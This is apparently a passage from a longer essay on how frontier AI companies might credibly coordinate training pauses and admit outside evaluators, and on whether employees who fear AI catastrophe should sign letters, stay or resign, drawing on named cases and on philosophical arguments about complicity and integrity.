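OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators the same day Amodei made it, but by early December no company was known to have copied another's training pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training in September, though OpenAI hadn't yet announced the stop. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than humans an AI should become, but announced no delay of their own. Google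 released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Google had little time to respond to the essay, although the prospectus had been public since October.

Stopping training looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, and admitting evaluators looks more like an assurance game. That would make sense, because a company that stops training gives up part of its lead, while one that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy. But companies copied a small sacrifice within hours and had only days or weeks to copy a large one, so the difference could shrink with more time.

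A company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether one could hold back for a year and survive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it, and the company could hardly give that up several times a year and stay in front. A pause of a few weeks also may not achieve much. According to Tech Trenches, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

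### Making a conditional promise believable

In the games above, a rival changes its choice in response to a commitment it believes. A company that won't stop alone can still make its commitment more believable without taking the payoff of 0 that comes from pacing alone.

Embedded evaluators can confirm whether a company is doing what it claims. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator can confirm that a training run hasn't started without publishing trade secrets, so protecting them is a weak reason to withhold that fact.

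A company can also publish a trigger, meaning the exact conditions under which it will hold back. Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did, but that lacks most of what a trigger needs. The company didn't specify which developers would have to pause, how long the pause would last or who would verify it, and an expectation is weaker than a promise. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has similar gaps. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier company to commit to the same. But as Tech Trenches pointed out, their proposal included no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

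Anthropic could promise, for example, to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted the same wait and let METR check it. Anthropic would give up nothing unless they agreed. Competition lawyers might worry about Anthropic publicly inviting rivals to hold back together, so it would probably want advice from the antitrust authorities first. That concern is a reason to ask for an antitrust waiver and to publish the text Anthropic would sign if it got one.

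A published trigger works only if the company is willing to stick to it, and people deciding whether to believe Anthropic will remember what happened in February. A promise is more convincing if the company can't change it alone. Anthropic could put the promise in a contract that others can enforce, or require the evaluators' consent to any change.

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law barring companies from training or deploying more capable models unless they met matching safety standards. This is in substance the 2023 pause clause, applied to every company. Anthropic could offer to restore the clause on the day its closest rivals adopt it, and they would then have to accept or explain why not.

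## The employees who signed, stayed or resigned

Only Anthropic's leaders can postpone one of its training runs, but any engineer working on one can stop contributing by resigning, without waiting for OpenAI to hold back or for Congress to pass a law. So critics can reasonably ask why employees of AI companies who call for restraint don't leave.

The largest group of such employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. The request concerns automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

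### Who signed

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signers include Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Recruiters and sales staff signed too. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

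*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because he took the headcounts from LinkedIn. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers work in other parts of Google.

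Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees didn't sign. Some presumably disagreed with the letter, and others may not have heard about it before it came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which doesn't take much courage. Yet almost a quarter of the early signers withheld their names. They may have been more worried about strangers online or a future employer than about their current one.

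### Does a signer who keeps working contradict herself?

The letter doesn't imply that anyone should stop building AI today, so an employee can sign it and keep working without contradiction. But further development makes the protections it asks for more urgent, and if companies build quickly, people will be using the new systems before those protections are in place.

Signers who work on more capable models are in a similar position, because they shorten the time governments have to develop the tools. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a comment beside his signature that AI models do more of his team's work every month. He said this had significantly sped up the team's progress, and that it seemed prudent to have the ability to slow down. He is consistent, but someone could still ask him how long he thinks the tools will take to develop and whether his team will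 leave that much time.

A signature shows that someone supports the request, but the signer may hold stronger views. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, for example, did not, so we don't know how dangerous he thinks AI is.

The comments vary widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a careful plan than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture and is wary of what governments might do with AI.

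Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". That fits Hadfield, but other signers want much more than the letter requests. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

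These demands are all for governments or companies to act together, so a signer can make them and keep her job without contradicting herself. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

A few comments are harder to reconcile with the commenter's job. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control. She called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international governance. Like Critch's imaginary lab, she was judging the activity itself, so a critic can ask why she helps a company that engages in it. Swante Scholz of Google conceded part of this criticism when he worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

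Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, thought the letter was too mild. The letter opens with the claim that AI could help create a much better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, somebody would close the bridge immediately. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with different views of the danger sign. If he is right, many signers are more frightened than their letter suggests, whereas hypocrites usually profess more than they believe.

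### Two letters from 2024

Employees had taken greater risks two years earlier. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them remained anonymous, according to The Hill. They wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, stop threatening critics' vested financial benefits, and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but they didn't ask the companies to slow down.

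They had good reason to ask, because a month earlier Vox had revealed that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the letter, had refused, although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the Vox report, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

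Three of the seven people who signed by name in 2024 also appear on the July 2026 list. Neel Nanda was at Google both times. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI before the first letter and were at Anthropic by the second. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", signed in 2026 as an Anthropic employee.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill he later vetoed. Some worked for companies that opposed the bill. Their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than most of those on "Pacing the Frontier", because these employees publicly contradicted their employers about a specific bill while Newsom was still deciding.

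### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk", as TechSpot quoted him.

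Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. So when he said that Anthropic wasn't acting responsibly, he seems to have meant that it was wrong to be in the race at all, not that it had broken a particular rule.

Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving. He had worked there for four months, and employees' equity only began to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

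Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He replied that Coxon was correct. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

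Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed too. He was speaking for himself, not the company, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers only had methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks had both signed the July letter, and neither announced that he was leaving. An Anthropic safety researcher, apparently Marks, told Coxon in a reply archived by The Code that he works there because he hopes to make extinction less likely.

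By contrast, Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He warned at the time that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

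These men broadly agreed about the danger, yet one left, two stayed and one joined. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon's research made models more capable, while the others work on making AI safer or overseeing the people who build it. Somebody who thinks AI may kill everyone has a stronger reason to give up Coxon's job than Hubinger's. But the two kinds of work aren't fully separate, because safety research also makes models easier to sell, and a company known for its safety researchers probably finds it easier to hire people like Coxon.

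### Complicity

People often resign to avoid complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examined complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid workers kept huge numbers of people alive, but organisers of the genocide controlled the camps and diverted some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other sections stayed longer.

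Lepora and Goodin hold that how much blame a contributor deserves depends, among other things, on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributes, how much her contribution matters, and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Complicity always counts against what she is doing, but other considerations can outweigh it. An aid worker in the camps could be complicit and still be right to stay if patients would have died without her.

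Several of these factors count against a pretraining researcher at Anthropic if what the company is doing is wrong. He knows what he is contributing to, he could easily find other well-paid work, and his research is central to making models more powerful. A recruiter's contribution is less direct, though the company couldn't grow without recruiters.

But an employee can be complicit only if the company is doing wrong. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best in a bad situation, so he may deny that it is. Coxon thought the company was acting irresponsibly, which made it much harder for him to justify staying. So an employee can agree with Coxon about the danger but disagree with him about complicity. An employee who also agrees that the company is acting irresponsibly needs another reason to stay, such as the lives her work might save.

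### George the chemist

Someone might also want to resign even if her leaving would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of reason in 1973 with a story about George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. His colleague says he isn't keen on them either, but if George turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will push the research forward more eagerly.

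If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. Asking him to drop it because another chemist is eager to do the work treats him as a mere channel between other people's plans and the best outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

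The story supports staying at an AI company less than it may seem to. George would do some good at the laboratory only because he would work with less zeal than his rival, while Anthropic and OpenAI hire unusually talented people who work very hard. An engineer who says that somebody worse would take her place has to explain how that person would be worse. If her replacement would just be a less capable engineer, the models would improve more slowly without her, which gives her a reason to leave. A safety researcher has a better case, because an indifferent successor might miss dangers that she would have found.

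Appeals to integrity don't always favour leaving, either, because they depend on what a person is most committed to. George cares most about having no part in these weapons. Hubinger may care most about making AI safe, and if so, leaving the company where he thinks he can do that would betray his commitment.

### What a resignation can prove

Giving something up can also make a warning more believable, because someone who didn't mean it usually wouldn't make the sacrifice. Economists call this a costly signal. Coxon made this point himself, telling Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

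The size of his sacrifice is unclear. Nobody has published the value of the shares he gave up, and a pretraining researcher can find another good job quickly. He also gained an audience, as his post had over 150 million views according to Fortune (2026). But he gave up his shares weeks before Anthropic listed, which would be odd if he was advertising the company. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives as well, which would be an odd way to help it.

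His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. Anthropic had roughly 5,500 employees. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of resigning with a dramatic public warning, regardless of how dangerous AI was, we should expect five or six such resignations a year. One is therefore unsurprising whether or not the danger is real. A sharp rise in such resignations, or one that revealed something specific, would be more informative.

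### Who would take the job instead?

Employees who stay often say that someone else would do their work if they left. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the company could replace them and how many people leave at once.

Suppose an ordinary engineer does 0.1% of a company's work on new models and a rare specialist does 1%. The company replaces everyone who leaves, but the replacements do less of the work than their predecessors did.

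| Who leaves | Share of the work they did | How much of it replacements do | Work the company loses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary engineer | 0.1% | 95% | 26 minutes |
| One rare specialist | 1% | 50% | Nearly 2 days |
| 500 ordinary engineers, all at once | 50% | 60% | 73 days |

The engineer who leaves alone is right that it makes almost no difference. If each of the 500 had only the effect she has, their departures would delay the company by about nine days in total. Leaving at once delays it eight times as long, because the company can't find and train 500 good engineers quickly. According to Trask's count, 546 Anthropic employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. Not all of them are engineers, but each could truthfully say that leaving alone would achieve almost nothing, even if leaving together would achieve a great deal.

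They could get around this with a conditional commitment, like one a company might make to its rivals, by promising to resign if enough colleagues do. Something similar worked in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. That threat was easy to believe because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A threat to leave frontier AI altogether would be harder to believe, because employees would give up much more by carrying it out. If they moved to a rival developer instead, the industry as a whole would lose little.

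If a specialist who trains models thinks the work is dangerous, being hard to replace gives her a reason to leave, because losing her will hurt her employer's work. For a specialist in safety, it is a reason to stay. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). If they are right, both reasons become more urgent.

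### Influence and access

Employees can also change what a company does. OpenAI's staff made its president back away from a political donation and got the company to drop its support for the Illinois liability bill. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and complaining as the two main responses to an organisation in decline. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave, but if the members who care most leave first, nobody remains to complain. If everyone at OpenAI who worried about safety had resigned in 2024, its leaders would probably have met less resistance in 2026.

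The argument for staying to influence a company is easy to abuse, because people can use it to justify keeping their salaries. It is also less plausible for a junior engineer, who can refuse only so many tasks before her manager replaces her. She could test it by writing down what she expects to change at the company, by what date, and what would make her leave. If nothing has changed by then, she has some evidence that she has less influence than she expected.

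Access to information is a better reason for some people to stay. Insiders see models months before the public, and they can tell when a company's statements don't match its practice. Pachocki, for example, wrote that he believed "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He could judge this partly from systems that outsiders had never used. Employees who leave lose this access, and their knowledge is soon out of date because the field moves so fast.

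### "If you think so, leave"

Telling a critic to leave is known among logicians as the traitorous critic fallacy, or *ergo decedo*, roughly "then go away" in Latin. Suppose a choir member complains that the wiring in the rehearsal hall is dangerous, and the chairman tells her to join another choir. That might have been sensible advice if she had complained only that she disliked the music, but the wiring will be just as dangerous for the other singers after she leaves.

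The same is true of AI. Resigning from Anthropic didn't make Coxon any safer from the catastrophe he described, and it didn't refute his claim that it was possible. It is still fair to ask Hubinger why he stays, but that question is about complicity, and a poor answer wouldn't change the odds that AI will kill everyone.

An employee who takes the advice to resign may only exchange one objection for another. While she works at the company, critics can call her a hypocrite or say she is promoting its shares. Once she has left, they can call her disgruntled and point out that she no longer knows what is going on. Either objection can be reasonable by itself, but as with Al Gore's flights, a listener can't count both her staying and her leaving as evidence for the same conclusion.

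Critics didn't treat Coxon quite as this bind would predict. Fortune complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question, what people should do. That is only partly fair, because he did urge researchers at AI companies to "take this moment to call for different conditions", though he didn't specify the conditions. Axios called the warnings from him, Hubinger and Marks vague and impossible to validate, but said it was reckless not to take them seriously. Some people suspected marketing, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders supported him. In these responses, nobody called him disgruntled. It would also have been hard to dismiss him as uninformed, since Hubinger and Marks had confirmed much of what he wrote.

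Hubinger may have had a worse reception than Coxon, which is what the bind predicts for people who stay. Axios reported that many people treated his post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from people who had stayed more shocking than the resignation.

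Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and met the kind of ridicule that others who leave might fear. He warned that the world was in peril and said he wanted to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called his resignation letter one of the wackiest anyone would ever read and made fun of its footnotes. Coxon wrote more plainly and named the companies he was accusing, which probably helped him.

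People who leave a company and people who stay are usually doubted for different reasons, so the two groups can support each other. A grudge might explain Coxon's warning, and a wish to raise the value of Anthropic's shares might explain Hubinger's, but neither motive explains both. Their agreement is harder to explain away, although two people from the same company aren't fully independent witnesses.

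Companies could make it easier for employees to leave and speak out. The principles in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would protect a critic's vested benefits, but Coxon's shares hadn't vested, so following them would not have reduced his loss. Anthropic could promise to let employees who resign over safety keep a share of their unvested equity. Resignations would then be weaker proof of sincerity, because employees would give up less money. But more people could afford to leave, and some might know about a specific failure, whereas Coxon said he had seen none at Anthropic.
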